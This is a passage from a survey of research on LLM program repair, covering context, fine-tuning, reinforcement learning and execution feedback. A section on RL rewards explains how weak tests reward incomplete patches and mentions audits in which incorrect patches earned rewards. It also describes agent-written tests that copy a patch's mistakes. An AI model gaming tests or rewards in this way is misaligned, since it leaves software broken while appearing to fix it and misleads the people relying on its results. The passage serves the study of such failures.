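| Whole file | 105 (28.3%) | 186 | 81 | $43.35 |
| Function and five past fixes | 116 (31.2%) | 59 | 197 | $7.26 |
| Function, five past fixes and feedback | 133 (35.8%) | 34 | 205 | $14.63 |

Giving the model whole files cost 13 times as much as giving it single functions and produced only five more passing patches. It prevented 134 compilation failures, probably because a file shows the imports, fields and other functions that a patch can use. But a compiler mainly checks that the code is well formed and that its names and types match. Test failures rose from 57 to 186 because most of the additional patches that compiled still did the wrong thing. The whole file often didn't show what the code was supposed to do.

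Extra context may affect repair results partly by changing how much code the model returns. Nashid and colleagues report that o4-mini tended to return complete code when given a whole file. When given a class, it often treated the class as a fragment and returned only part of it, which may explain why class context led to worse results than function context.

Each additional passing patch cost about 25 cents with past fixes and $8 with whole files. The past fixes came from other bugs in the collection that developers had already fixed, and the researchers tried six ways of choosing the five most similar examples. Comparing the text of the code worked best. When they used the same similarity model to compare syntax trees, o4-mini passed only 23.7%, less than with no examples. Nashid and colleagues think the similarity model handled trees badly because it had learned from text.

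In the last row, the model was also given the compiler error or failing test from its own patch and tried again, so some of the further gain may come from more attempts. Most of the benefit went to bugs with edits close together. Compared with the function alone, past fixes and feedback raised the pass rate from 30% to 41% for bugs with a one-file fix, but only from 21% to 26% for multi-file bugs.

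Newer systems draw on far more past fixes. *MemGovern* (2026) gives an agent a searchable collection of about 135,000 records built from GitHub issues and the patches that resolved them. *Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that other systems that reuse past repairs produce generic hints because they put those repairs into the prompt without adapting them to the new bug.

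### Sixty-one combinations of context

The GPT-5-mini study varied three levels of context on all 500 Verified tasks: files, "elements" (functions, classes and global variables) and lines. The model had one attempt per combination and could not run anything. The choice of files determined how much code it saw, while the elements and lines mostly pointed to places within that code.

Each of the last three rows below averages 20 combinations of elements and lines:

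| Files in the prompt | Average length of the files | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.6% |
| Faulty files only | 12,000 tokens | 58.2% |
| Faulty files and files linked to them by imports | 96,000 tokens | 59.1% |
| Faulty files and related files chosen by a model | 58,000 tokens | 60.9% |

The files chosen by a model helped in 19 of 20 matched comparisons, but the gain was small for almost five times as much code. It may be even smaller in practice, because the model that chose the files had a list of the exact files, elements and lines that the developers changed, which someone repairing a new bug wouldn't have.

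Naming the faulty functions and classes led to nine more solved tasks on average. Also naming related functions and classes made little further difference, whether a model or a map of function calls selected them. Marking lines had the least effect, changing the average by no more than four tasks whether the marked lines were the faulty ones, the ten lines on either side of them or other lines connected to them.

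A difference of four tasks could easily be chance. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice with identical prompts, and about 9% of the outcomes changed. If GPT-5-mini is equally variable, the total solved would typically differ by about seven between two identical runs on 500 tasks. The 63.4% record is also the best of 60 single runs, so luck probably contributed to it.

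In one Django bug, a function that looks up records by a unique field rejected fields that a developer had made unique through a separate constraint. Given only the faulty file, GPT-5-mini wrote its own rough check for such constraints. When the prompt included related files, it found and used Django's existing list of these constraints, `total_unique_constraints`.

### How much context a multi-file fix needs

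Sam-Bodden tested multi-file fixes directly, using 70 of the 71 multi-file tasks in Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a single prompt containing the files that the developers had changed, in one of three forms:

| What the prompt showed | Average length | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 25,400 tokens | 19 of 70 |
| The code to edit and an outline of the rest | 8,600 tokens | 23 of 70 |
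| The code to edit alone | 6,900 tokens | 25 of 70 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The two shorter forms also had an advantage because they showed which parts of each file needed editing. The model still failed 45 of the 70 tasks when it had all the code that the developers changed and little else. An agent would probably fail less often, since it could read more code and run the tests.

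Summaries were a poor substitute for code. Sam-Bodden asked Sonnet 4.6 a set of 45 questions about how 15 Python classes behave. The model answered 27 correctly when given the source code but only four when given a prose summary, even when it had written the summary itself.

*Skip the Compressor* (2026) also found that unaltered code worked better. On 300 issues, with prompts of equal length, a few whole files led to more repairs than retrieved fragments or files with the less important words removed. Retrieval often missed the files that needed editing, and the shortened files no longer contained the exact text that a patch has to quote.

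### Knowledge of the bug, the repository and the project

Ehsani and colleagues added context in layers to 314 Python bugs, each with a fix inside one function. They moved to the next layer only for the bugs that a model had not yet fixed:

| Layer | What it contains | Fixed by Llama 3.3 | Fixed by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Faulty function, failing tests, errors, variable values and bug report | 207 | 197 |
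| Repository | Related functions and classes, files that often change together, latest change to the function | 235 | 221 |
| Project | Documentation and past issues | 250 | 229 |

The share of bugs Llama fixed rose from about two thirds to four fifths. However, each added layer of context also gave the models ten more attempts at every unfixed bug, and no comparison run gave them ten more attempts with the old context. Llama's chance of success on a single attempt rose only from 47% to 50% with the repository layer and stayed at 50% with the project layer. The extra attempts may therefore explain much of the rise in bugs fixed.

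Even the first layer included the values that each program's variables should have had. The researchers found these by running the fixed version of the program, which a real repair tool would lack.

Documentation supplied facts that were missing from the code. In youtube-dl, a video downloader, a function mishandled some whole numbers that began with zero. The documentation search returned a requirement to recognise decimal, hexadecimal and octal numbers, and the model then wrote a correct patch.

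At least one of the two models failed on each of 99 bugs, and 39 of those bugs had every type of context available. The unfixed functions were longer, averaging 65 lines compared with 50. One display bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, was in a 209-line function with no structural links to the rest of the code. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that a model would need to see the effect of its edits to repair such a bug.

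When a tool uses project history, the code that changed is more useful than the programmer's description of the change. Ho and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly fixed 21 of 150 Java regression bugs when it had only the message from the change that caused each bug, and 29 when it also had the changed code. In practice, a tool must first identify the change that caused the bug. *HAFixAgent* (2025) describes a tool that uses the last commit to touch the faulty lines, which is a reasonable guess, but that commit may not have introduced the bug.

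Some projects also include instruction files for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring, but did not perform significantly better.

### Maps for agents

An agent can find much of this context by itself, so a map of the code has to offer something beyond an ordinary search. MAPLE, a tool that Nashid and colleagues built for their study of coding agents, returns the source of a class or function on request. They tried it with their two weaker agents on 82 multi-hunk bugs:

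| Agent | Changed every file the developers changed | Patch compiled | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 42 | 81 | 39 |
| Gemini CLI with MAPLE | 48 | 76 | 47 |
| Qwen Code | 34 | 77 | 24 |
| Qwen Code with MAPLE | 35 | 77 | 26 |

With MAPLE, Gemini CLI's pass rate rose by about ten percentage points, a relative increase of about 21%. Its unsuccessful patches may have become more harmful, since the average patch left 1.8 more tests failing than before it was applied, compared with 1.0 without MAPLE. Qwen Code gained less, perhaps because it used MAPLE less well. For 11 bugs, it requested only a list of folders and no code. The researchers did not try MAPLE with Claude Code or Codex, which already passed about nine in ten of the full set of bugs.

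Another experiment found almost no gain in repair from maps. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, gave Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, five different maps on 253 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Each agent with a map had to consult it before reading any files:

| Map | Tasks resolved | Tokens used, compared with no map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | |
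| What each file defines | 50.6% | 21% fewer |
| Which functions call which | 46.2% | 26% fewer |
| Which files import which | 49.4% | 23% fewer |
| Searchable documentation and comments | 44.3% | 19% fewer |
| All four combined | 50.6% | 17% fewer |

The maps did help the agent find code. In a separate test on Linux kernel bug reports, the agent included the right file among its ten guesses 72% of the time without a map and 83% with the combined map. But the agent often found the right files and still failed to fix the bug. Across the five maps, the agent failed with a map but succeeded without one in 124 cases. In 100 of them, it had edited the right files but written a wrong patch. Each agent tried each task only once, so many of these failures may be due to chance.

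None of the maps helped with three types of task:

- **Replacing something throughout the code.** The maps showed where a name was defined but not every place that used it.
- **Creating a new file.** There was nothing yet for the map to find.
- **Fixing files in other formats.** The maps covered Python code but left out settings files, for example.

A map of Python calls or imports would likewise miss the web shop's link between a payment and `invoice.py`, which exists only in `settings.yaml`.

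A different kind of map might help with the first type. In *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) store facts about a program in a database, and a model writes queries that return every match. When asked for all functions in the astronomy library Astropy with more than 15 inputs, excluding those that set up new objects, their system found the two that qualified. A large replacement needs a complete list like this, though finding every place is only the first step in the repair.

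### When context makes a repair worse

Extra code can mislead a model about what the program should do. In SymPy, the function that measures the distance between two points ignored any coordinate that one of them lacked. It gave the distance from (2, 0) to (1, 0, 2) as 1 instead of √5. With only the faulty function highlighted, GPT-5-mini correctly treated the missing coordinate as zero. When the prompt also highlighted related code for two- and three-dimensional points, the model concluded that the function should not compare points of different dimensions and made it reject such pairs.

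Irrelevant code can also lead a model to change too much. Another Django bug needed a small correction to how the program built a database constraint. GPT-5-mini made that correction when given only the faulty file. With related files added, it rewrote a larger block and made an indentation error that broke working code.

A map of function calls can lead an agent to the wrong code. In one Linux bug, a WiFi card stopped working when the computer went to sleep. The map led Claude Code to the power-management code, but the fault was in the card's driver, which had no direct call connecting it to the code in the bug report. Without the map, the agent's keyword search ranked the driver first.

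Extra context can waste tokens even when the model gets the right answer. The report for another Linux bug named the faulty file, and Claude Code found it quickly without the documentation map. With the map, it kept exploring the same file and used almost 28 times as many tokens.

### Which of the hard faults context can help

Context can help with a multi-file fault by showing which files depend on one another and what names and formats they share. This should help weaker agents and one-shot models most, because they are more likely to miss a file. But context doesn't ensure that the edits are consistent with one another, as Sonnet 4.6's 45 failures show.

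For a business-logic fault, extra context can supply a rule only if someone has recorded it in the code, the documents or the project's history.

Source files and ordinary code maps help least with asynchronous faults because they don't show which operations can overlap. For that information, a model needs something like ConFixAgent's happens-before graph or the race reports that Dr.Fix starts from.

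## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add

Training on repairs has raised the scores of small models by about 3 to 20 percentage points. A much stronger model gained about four points from a further round of training in September 2026. Few of these experiments report multi-file, business-logic or asynchronous faults separately, so it is still mostly an inference that models struggle with such faults because their training data contain too few of them.

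### Learning from finished fixes

Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text and code. In *supervised* fine-tuning, researchers give the model a faulty program and train it to predict the correct version, one token at a time. Training lowers a number called the loss:

```
loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + ... + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁ ... yₙ₋₁)]
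```

Here *x* is the faulty code with any evidence about the bug, and *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens of the correct fix. Each *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

For the web shop's shipping fault, *x* is the code with `total > 50` plus the customer's complaint, and the target is `if total >= 50:`. Suppose the model gives `>=` a probability of 20% when it reaches the operator. That token adds −ln(0.2) = 1.61 to the loss. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make `>=` more likely. Once its probability reaches 90%, the token adds only 0.11.

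The same method works on recordings of successful agent runs. The input includes everything the agent had seen so far, and the loss counts only the text the agent produced, such as its commands and edits.

This loss measures how closely the output matches one particular fix, whether or not the code works. If the recorded fix for the €2,000 shirt converts the price in `invoice.py`, an equally good conversion in `checkout.py` gets a high loss.

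### Fixes with several hunks

*Comprehensive Fine-Tuning Large Language Models of Code for Automated Program Repair* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning ten families of open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models produced each fix from a single prompt and most date from 2023 or before.

On an older version of Defects4J, the fine-tuned UniXcoder correctly fixed 25 multi-hunk bugs, compared with 16 for DEAR, an earlier tool designed for such bugs. In the same study, StarCoder2 did best among the larger models, fixing 14 of 33 selected multi-hunk bugs, 26 of which needed only two edits. The prompts marked the faulty code, which helps a great deal. In a separate test on short Java functions, marking it raised the share of exact fixes by another model, CodeT5, from 25% to 48%.

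The clearest evidence on larger fixes comes from security flaws in C and C++. An answer counted only if it was identical to the developers' fix. The last column shows the *pⁿ* calculation for independent edits, assuming that each edit has a 75% chance of being right:

| Hunks in the fix | Fixed by CodeT5 | Expected if edits were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 64% | 56% |
| 4 | 54% | 32% |
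| 5 | 31% | 24% |
| 8 | 13% | 10% |
| 10 or more | 5% | 6% or less |

CodeT5 did about as well as would be expected if each edit succeeded or failed independently, or better. The fall from 75% to 5% could therefore come from ordinary errors adding up, without any special weakness in coordinating edits. Long fixes are also harder to match word for word, and the model could handle only 512 tokens.

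More training examples brought quickly diminishing returns. InCoder, a model with 6 billion parameters, fixed 62 of 163 small Java bugs without fine-tuning, 73 after training on 10,000 examples, and 81 after another 90,000. This training used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. When Huang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the count rose to 69 and then fell to 55, fewer than without fine-tuning.

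### Training on the reason for a change

A finished fix shows what changed but not why. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Fine-Tuning for Enhanced Program Repair with LLMs*, tried to teach both with a method called MORepair. They took 1,600 pairs of faulty and repaired programs, had GPT-4 explain each repair, and added two losses together:

```
total loss = loss on the fix + λ × loss on the fix and its explanation
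```

λ sets how much the explanation counts. In one example, a student's calculator program mishandled brackets, and GPT-4 explained the order in which the program should apply operations and how it should treat an opening bracket.

The table shows how often at least one of ten patches by CodeLlama 13B passed the tests:

| Training | C++ bugs | Java bugs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69.9% |
| Fixes only | 64.0% | 76.7% |
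| Fixes and explanations | 69.5% | 77.9% |

Explanations added nine repairs among the 164 C++ bugs but only two among the 163 Java bugs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 98.2% on the C++ bugs and 89.0% on the Java bugs, so using a better general model improved repair far more than either kind of training. The C++ collection has only 21 multi-hunk bugs, too few to show whether explanations help with scattered edits. A later version of the study, *MORepair* (2025), adds a repository-level benchmark and reports improvements of 11.4% to 56.0% across all its tests.

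### A small model for one repository

A company might hope to teach a small model the conventions of its own code. Țerna (2026), in *Fixing on the Fly*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried to teach Qwen3-8B the conventions of Django through *distillation*, which trains a small model on the output of larger ones.

Larger models tried to write Django methods from their descriptions and revised them after failed tests. Each repair example contained a method's description, a faulty attempt, the error from the failed test and a correct version. If a larger model never succeeded, Țerna paired its last attempt with Django's code.

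Within five attempts, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 76.5% of 397 other Django methods before training and 82.4% after training on 5,300 examples, a gain of about 23 methods. Adding written reasoning from larger models did not improve this result. Explanations may have helped more in the MORepair experiment because its models, unlike Qwen3-8B, had not been trained to reason before answering.

The gain didn't carry over to finding and fixing whole issues. On 220 Django issues from SWE-bench, where the model had to search the repository and use tools, it resolved 20% before training and 17% afterwards. A version trained on 14,051 examples, with all its parameters updated, resolved only 9.6%. The examples covered isolated methods and never involved searching a repository. Training on local repairs can evidently damage the skills an agent needs for multi-file repairs.

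### Learning from tests

In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts and earns a reward for good ones. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, use the usual reward for coding agents:

```
reward = 1 if the patch applies and passes every
         fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test
       = 0 otherwise

goal: make the average reward as high as possible
```

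Any fix that passes earns the reward, so a model can learn from a solution that no developer wrote. To decide which behaviour to encourage, Zhao and colleagues compare several attempts at the same task:

```
advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the other attempts
```

Suppose a model tries to fix the €2,000 shirt fault eight times. One patch corrects both the basket and the invoice, three correct only the basket, and four correct neither. The tests check both files, so only the first patch passes. Each patch's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven, so the first gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each of the others gets 0 − 1/7 ≈ −0.14. Training makes the actions in the successful run more likely and those in the other seven slightly less likely.

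If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The model could therefore fail to improve on the hardest faults. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. With 64 attempts per task, the number used for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the chance rises to 47%, but training requires more computation.

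A single reward at the end of a run also doesn't show which steps mattered. If a successful run included a pointless search, training encourages the search along with the correct edit. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) addresses this by returning to a chosen step, trying a different action and running the task to the end again. The difference between the two final rewards becomes the advantage for that step. This improved a 14-billion-parameter model on three repair benchmarks.

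### Repositories that a model can practise in

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of tasks with working software and tests. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith are two well-known collections of such tasks. SWE-RL avoids running code by rewarding patches that resemble the developers' fix, but this again penalises good patches that differ from that fix.

Real bugs with usable tests are scarce, so some researchers have language models create new ones. *Synthetic Repo level Bug Dataset for Training Automated Program Repair Models* describes SWE-Synth, a collection of bugs made by having a model rewrite working code so that it fails.

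Many teams combine both kinds of training. *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, starts with supervised training on selected agent runs and continues with reinforcement learning. *SERA* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve the best models, because it doesn't depend on a stronger teacher. But reinforcement learning is unstable and needs a lot of infrastructure, so many small teams can't use it.

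Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba built about 32,000 candidate tasks from changes to public repositories. When they trained one model on a mixture of tasks, it got better at some kinds of software while getting worse at others. So they trained three copies of a 27-billion-parameter model: one for services, data and security, one for user-facing applications, and one for systems and tools. They then trained a single model to imitate, on each task, the copy trained for that kind of software.

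| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 67.9% | 71.8% |

The gain on Multilingual is more trustworthy than the gain on Pro V2, because the researchers used tasks from SWE-bench Pro to choose the best version of each copy, which could have inflated the Pro V2 gain.

These scores group tasks by kind of software, so they don't directly measure whether multi-file repair improved. The researchers labelled 59.2% of the tasks in the original Pro as involving changes across several modules. If the mix is similar in V2, the model must have solved at least 69% of V2's multi-module tasks before this training and at least 77% after it, so it already had most of its ability to make such changes.

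### A reward covers only what the tests check

Suppose the shop's tests check the basket but not the invoice. The same eight attempts at the shirt fault now get very different advantages:

| Patch | Attempts | Tests check both files | Tests check only the basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects basket and invoice | 1 | +1.00 | +0.57 |
| Corrects only the basket | 3 | −0.14 | +0.57 |
| Corrects neither | 4 | −0.14 | −0.57 |

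With the weaker tests, training reinforces the incomplete patch as strongly as the complete one. Because there are three times as many incomplete patches, training mostly reinforces stopping after fixing the basket.

The other hard faults have the same problem. Both refund patches for the €100 jacket pass the shop's one test, so the model can't learn from the reward which policy the shop follows. The patch that only shortens the gap in the lamp purchase would earn the full reward whenever the two orders didn't collide during the test. Zhao and colleagues cite recent audits in which incorrect patches earned rewards. They check their own tasks and block known ways of cheating.

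Tests that demand unstated details, such as a function named `format_cents`, can also distort training by rewarding the model for guessing names. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to catch such tasks. An agent listed the requirements that followed from the prompt and the existing code before it looked at the hidden tests.

### Whether training data explain the gap

The training-data explanation is that small fixes are plentiful, business rules are private, and ordering faults are hard to turn into repeatable tests. Each claim is plausible, but it is harder to show that a shortage of training examples causes the failures.

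Most fixes in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual change a single file (66.0% in Multilingual, by Zhao and colleagues' labels). But large fixes are also harder in themselves, and CodeT5's results on security flaws are roughly what accumulating errors would produce.

Judging by a rough test using the same experiment, a shortage of training examples may have hurt repair a little, but it doesn't explain much. Huang and colleagues suggest that the shortage limited repair, since 55 of the 97 types of flaw in the training data had fewer than ten examples. Added together, however, their results show that CodeT5 fixed 33 of 60 flaws of these rare types (55%), compared with about 60% for the four most common labels.

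**Business rules.** Luo, Keung and colleagues note in *When Fine-Tuning LLMs Meets Data Privacy* that most code repositories are private. They simulated several organisations training a shared model without exchanging code, by sending only the changes to a small set of extra parameters. With 1,239 private programs, this improved repair by up to about 17% and nearly matched the results of training on all the programs together. The test bugs were in short, self-contained Java functions, so the experiment doesn't show that private code teaches business rules. Even if private code does teach them, a model that learned common refund policies from other companies' code still wouldn't know which policy a particular shop had chosen.

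After the Django training, most of the remaining failures were methods that ran but gave the wrong result. Țerna attributes these failures to missing knowledge of the codebase, but ordinary logic mistakes also produce this kind of failure.

**Ordering faults.** The process of building training tasks selects against ordering faults. Zhao and colleagues run the tests repeatedly on the developers' fix and drop tasks with inconsistent results. Like SWE-bench's selection rules, this probably removes many timing faults, though none of these studies counted them.

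In the one direct measurement, however, CodeT5 repaired race conditions about as well as security flaws overall. It reproduced the developers' fix for 66% of the 58 race conditions in the test set, compared with 65% of all the flaws. The input marked the faulty code, so the model didn't have to discover that two operations could overlap. The examples were also split randomly between training and testing, so similar code may have appeared in both. Still, the model learned many of these fixes from only 197 training examples of race conditions when it was shown where to make them.

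A proper test would train two copies of one model on equal amounts of data, one dataset with many multi-file or ordering faults and the other with few, and compare the copies on new faults of each kind. None of these studies did this. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who saw uneven progress across kinds of software. This suggests that a model's gains depend on the kind of task as well as the amount of training.

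## What feedback from running the code adds

A good failing test helps an agent more than other information about a bug. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that giving agents the developers' own tests raised their bug-fix success rate from 23% to 67%. Agents rarely write such tests themselves, and only 20.5% of their attempts fully reproduced the problem. Error messages help mainly when the program crashes close to the fault, and multi-file, business-logic and asynchronous faults often cause no crash.

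### Once round the loop

An agent repairing the €2,000 shirt fault might work like this:

1. **Reproduce.** It writes a test that puts a €20 shirt in the basket. The test fails with "expected 20, got 2000".
2. **Patch.** It divides the price by 100 in `basket.py`, but types `item.prise` instead of `item.price`.
3. **Compile.** A Java compiler would reject the misspelt name. Python doesn't check such names in advance, so the agent goes straight to the next step.
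4. **Run.** The test crashes.
5. **Read the result.** The error message gives the misspelt name and its line.
6. **Revise.** The agent corrects the spelling and runs the tests again. They all pass, so it stops.

The agent found its spelling mistake at once because the program crashed on that line. But the invoice still shows €2,000. That fault causes no crash and no test covers it, so the agent stops with half of the bug unfixed.

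### What each signal reveals

The signals are in rough order, from the least revealing to the most:

| Signal | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | The line that breaks the rules of the language | Whether valid code does the right thing |
| Failing test | One input, with the expected and actual results | Which line is wrong |
| Stack trace | Where the program crashed and the calls that led there | Where the bad value came from |
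| Execution trace | The variables' values at each step of one run | Which of those values are wrong |
| Debugger | Any value at any step, on request | Where to look |
| Formal specification | The required result for every input it covers | Whether the specification itself is right |

The order is approximate because stack traces, execution traces and debuggers help a model find the fault, while tests and specifications define what counts as a repair.

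For a single failing test, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, give a mathematical version of the ranking:

```
information in pass/fail ≤ information in the result ≤ information in the trace
```

"Information" here means how much a signal narrows down the location of the fault. The ranking holds because the full trace includes the result, and the result determines whether the test passes. The ranking describes the most a model could learn from each signal, but a model may not be able to use everything in a long trace.

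Li and colleagues measured the practical value of several signals by giving them to SWE-agent, the general coding agent, one at a time. For bug fixes, the success rates were:

| Extra information | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2% |
| Exact places to edit | 37.1% |
| Functions that the fix should use | 37.7% |
| Chain of calls around the fault | 39.8% |
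| Tests that reproduce the bug | 67.3% |

The reproduction tests had an advantage because the researchers also used them to judge the patches. But when the researchers replaced the tests with a prose description of the requirements, the benefit fell by only 4%. Most of the tests' value therefore came from making clear what the program should do.

Tests written by a model also helped, if the model was strong enough. A weaker model's success rose by 19 to 28 percentage points when it used tests written by a stronger model. No kind of information that the weaker model extracted for itself raised its success by more than about four points.

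### Crashes and wrong answers

In 2024, Tian and colleagues tested whether giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (June 2023 versions) the messages from running a faulty program helped them repair it. The messages helped with syntax and reference errors but tended to make the results worse for logic errors. The researchers think this happened because the messages often contained low-level details that had little to do with the faulty logic.

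Adnan and Kuhn explain the difference by how a fault becomes visible. First the faulty line runs, then it produces a wrong value, and then that value reaches the output. A crash usually happens at the second stage, near the fault. A wrong answer appears only after the third, and the error message points to the test line that compared the results, wherever the fault is.

Learning only that a fix failed narrows the search especially slowly. Suppose a bug has 1,000 possible fixes, all equally likely. Identifying the right one takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). Learning that one fix failed rules out only that fix, which provides about 0.001 bits. A model that gets no other feedback has to rely on good guesses.

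Even a crash may need investigation. *DebugRepair* (2026) describes a bug in a Java charting library, where a function limits a number to an allowed range but then mistakenly calculates a colour from the original number. An input of −0.5 produces an invalid colour, which crashes the program. Printing the variables shows that the limited value is correctly 0 but the colour is −127, so the colour must come from the wrong variable.

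Knowledge of the project can also make an error message more useful. In *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (2026), a system repaired 67 of 113 failed programs using error messages alone, and 88 when it also retrieved project knowledge related to the error.

### Whether the 2024 finding still holds

Newer evidence supports a weaker version of the finding. In the *ORACLE-SWE* experiments, 281 of the 1,032 Python tasks (27%) produced a stack trace that reached the project's own code. For the rest, Li and colleagues substituted a record of the calls that led to the code needing the edit. On SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent issues, GPT-5 solved 64% of the tasks with a real stack trace and 40% of those with a substitute. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 87% and 84%. The tasks with real traces are not the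 same as those with substitutes, though, and bugs that cause a crash may be easier to fix even without a trace.

Adnan and Kuhn looked at which failures remained after repeated repair. Four Qwen2.5 models from 2024 wrote short programs and had up to five chances to correct each one using its error messages. On BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, wrong answers made up 79% of the remaining failures. In earlier runs on the same benchmark, they had made up about half of all errors along the way. The models evidently fixed crashes more easily than wrong answers.

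But a failing test can help with logic errors if it includes the expected result. With failing tests in the prompt, Xiang and colleagues' SRepair system produced passing patches for most of the logic bugs in *DebugBench*. The 2024 result therefore applies to the particular messages Tian and colleagues used, not to all feedback on logic errors. None of these studies repeated the comparison on the strongest models of late 2026.

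### Showing the model every value

Without an execution trace, a model has to infer each step the program took. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of getting 50 steps right. Adnan and Kuhn therefore took tasks that the ordinary repair loop had failed to solve, ran each failing test, and wrote the variables' values beside the lines that produced them.

Some of those tasks might have succeeded on another try without any feedback, so the researchers compared the traces with six fresh attempts. The totals combine all four models:

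| Benchmark | Tasks the ordinary loop failed | Solved by fresh attempts | Solved with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for traces on BigCodeBench, which is still ahead of fresh attempts.)

Traces helped on BigCodeBench, where all the tests are visible and many mistakes are slips in the code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder algorithm puzzles, some tests are hidden, so the researchers could not supply traces for them. But traces didn't help even with the visible tests. If a model has chosen the wrong algorithm, a trace shows what that algorithm did but gives little indication of the right one.

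Giving the model more traces didn't always help. It solved 261 of the BigCodeBench tasks with a trace for every failing test, compared with 299 with a single trace. A trace can also lead a model to a patch that fits only the recorded run. In *From Guessing to Seeing*, Wu and Wu (2026) try to prevent this by having several agents check one another's patches against the recorded values. Their system correctly fixed 392 Defects4J bugs.

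### When an agent can't run the project

An agent gets none of these signals if it can't run the code. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that sets up software projects automatically, then tested coding agents on issues from those projects in six languages. Even in these ready-made environments, agents that failed to reproduce a bug or check a fix mostly failed because they did not know how to run the project. Both kinds of failure were more common on Windows. GPT-5.2 sorted the failed runs by cause, and its totals differed from human labels by up to 20%, so the exact share for each cause is uncertain.

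Getting a project running from nothing is harder. In a test on 152 versions of well-known projects, SWE-agent with GPT-5 got 62.5% of them running, and the specialised system got 78.9%. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5, the figures rose to 81.6% and 90.8%. Some projects needed a database, a password for an outside service, or more time and memory than the agent had. A web shop might well need all of these, plus a simulated bank.

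### When the agent writes the wrong test

Agents that can run the project may still test the wrong thing. In the *ORACLE-SWE* study, the tests that agents wrote to reproduce a bug turned out as follows:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully reproduced the bug | 20.5% |
| Missed some cases | 55.5% |
| Did not reproduce the bug | 12.5% |
| Agent did not know how to run the project | 11.5% |

The largest group is the riskiest to repair, because a test that covers only some cases can pass while part of the fault remains.

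*AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o plays five roles, including a Tester that writes tests and a Debugger that revises the patch when they fail. The full system solved 42 of 100 tasks from a smaller version of SWE-bench. It solved 31 without the Debugger and 28 without the Tester. Most of the benefit came from the first two revisions.

The Tester sees the new code before it writes the tests, so it can copy a mistake from the patch into the test. Kumar and colleagues examined 30 failed tasks and blamed eight on poor patches. In about three of those eight (34%), the tests were brittle because they covered only the failure already seen or depended on details that the patch could change, such as a function's name. Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is. Failing to find the right code was a more common cause, accounting for 12 of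 the 30 failures.

### Getting stuck and breaking working code

Repeated attempts often bring little progress. In Adnan and Kuhn's ordinary loop, 28% of the repair attempts on the hardest BigCodeBench tasks returned exactly the same code. Giving the model a trace reduced this to 8%. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found that when models, including GPT-5.3 Codex, directed their own repairs, most of the problems they solved were solved in the first two passes. After that, they kept changing the same places in similar ways.

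*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests that Python's error messages can make a small model more likely to repeat a failed line because they quote it. Stronger agents seem to get stuck less often. Loops of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of GPT-4's failures in an early SWE-agent study, but less than 4% of failures among the newer models in the *RepoLaunch* tests.

Without any tests, repeated repair can make programs worse. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, took 800 C++ programs from programming contests, some correct and some faulty, and repeatedly asked a model to fix any bugs. The model never saw a test result or its own earlier changes. The researchers used tests only to measure what happened. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with randomness switched off, the rates per pass were:

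| Starting programs | How the model edited | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One small edit | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Faulty | One small edit | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Correct | Whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Faulty | Whole file | 10.1% | 7.3% |

With small edits, the model broke correct programs much faster than it repaired faulty ones. If the rates in the first row stayed constant, most programs would eventually be wrong:

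```
long-run share correct = repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate)
                       = 6.2 / (6.2 + 29.3)
                       = 17%
```

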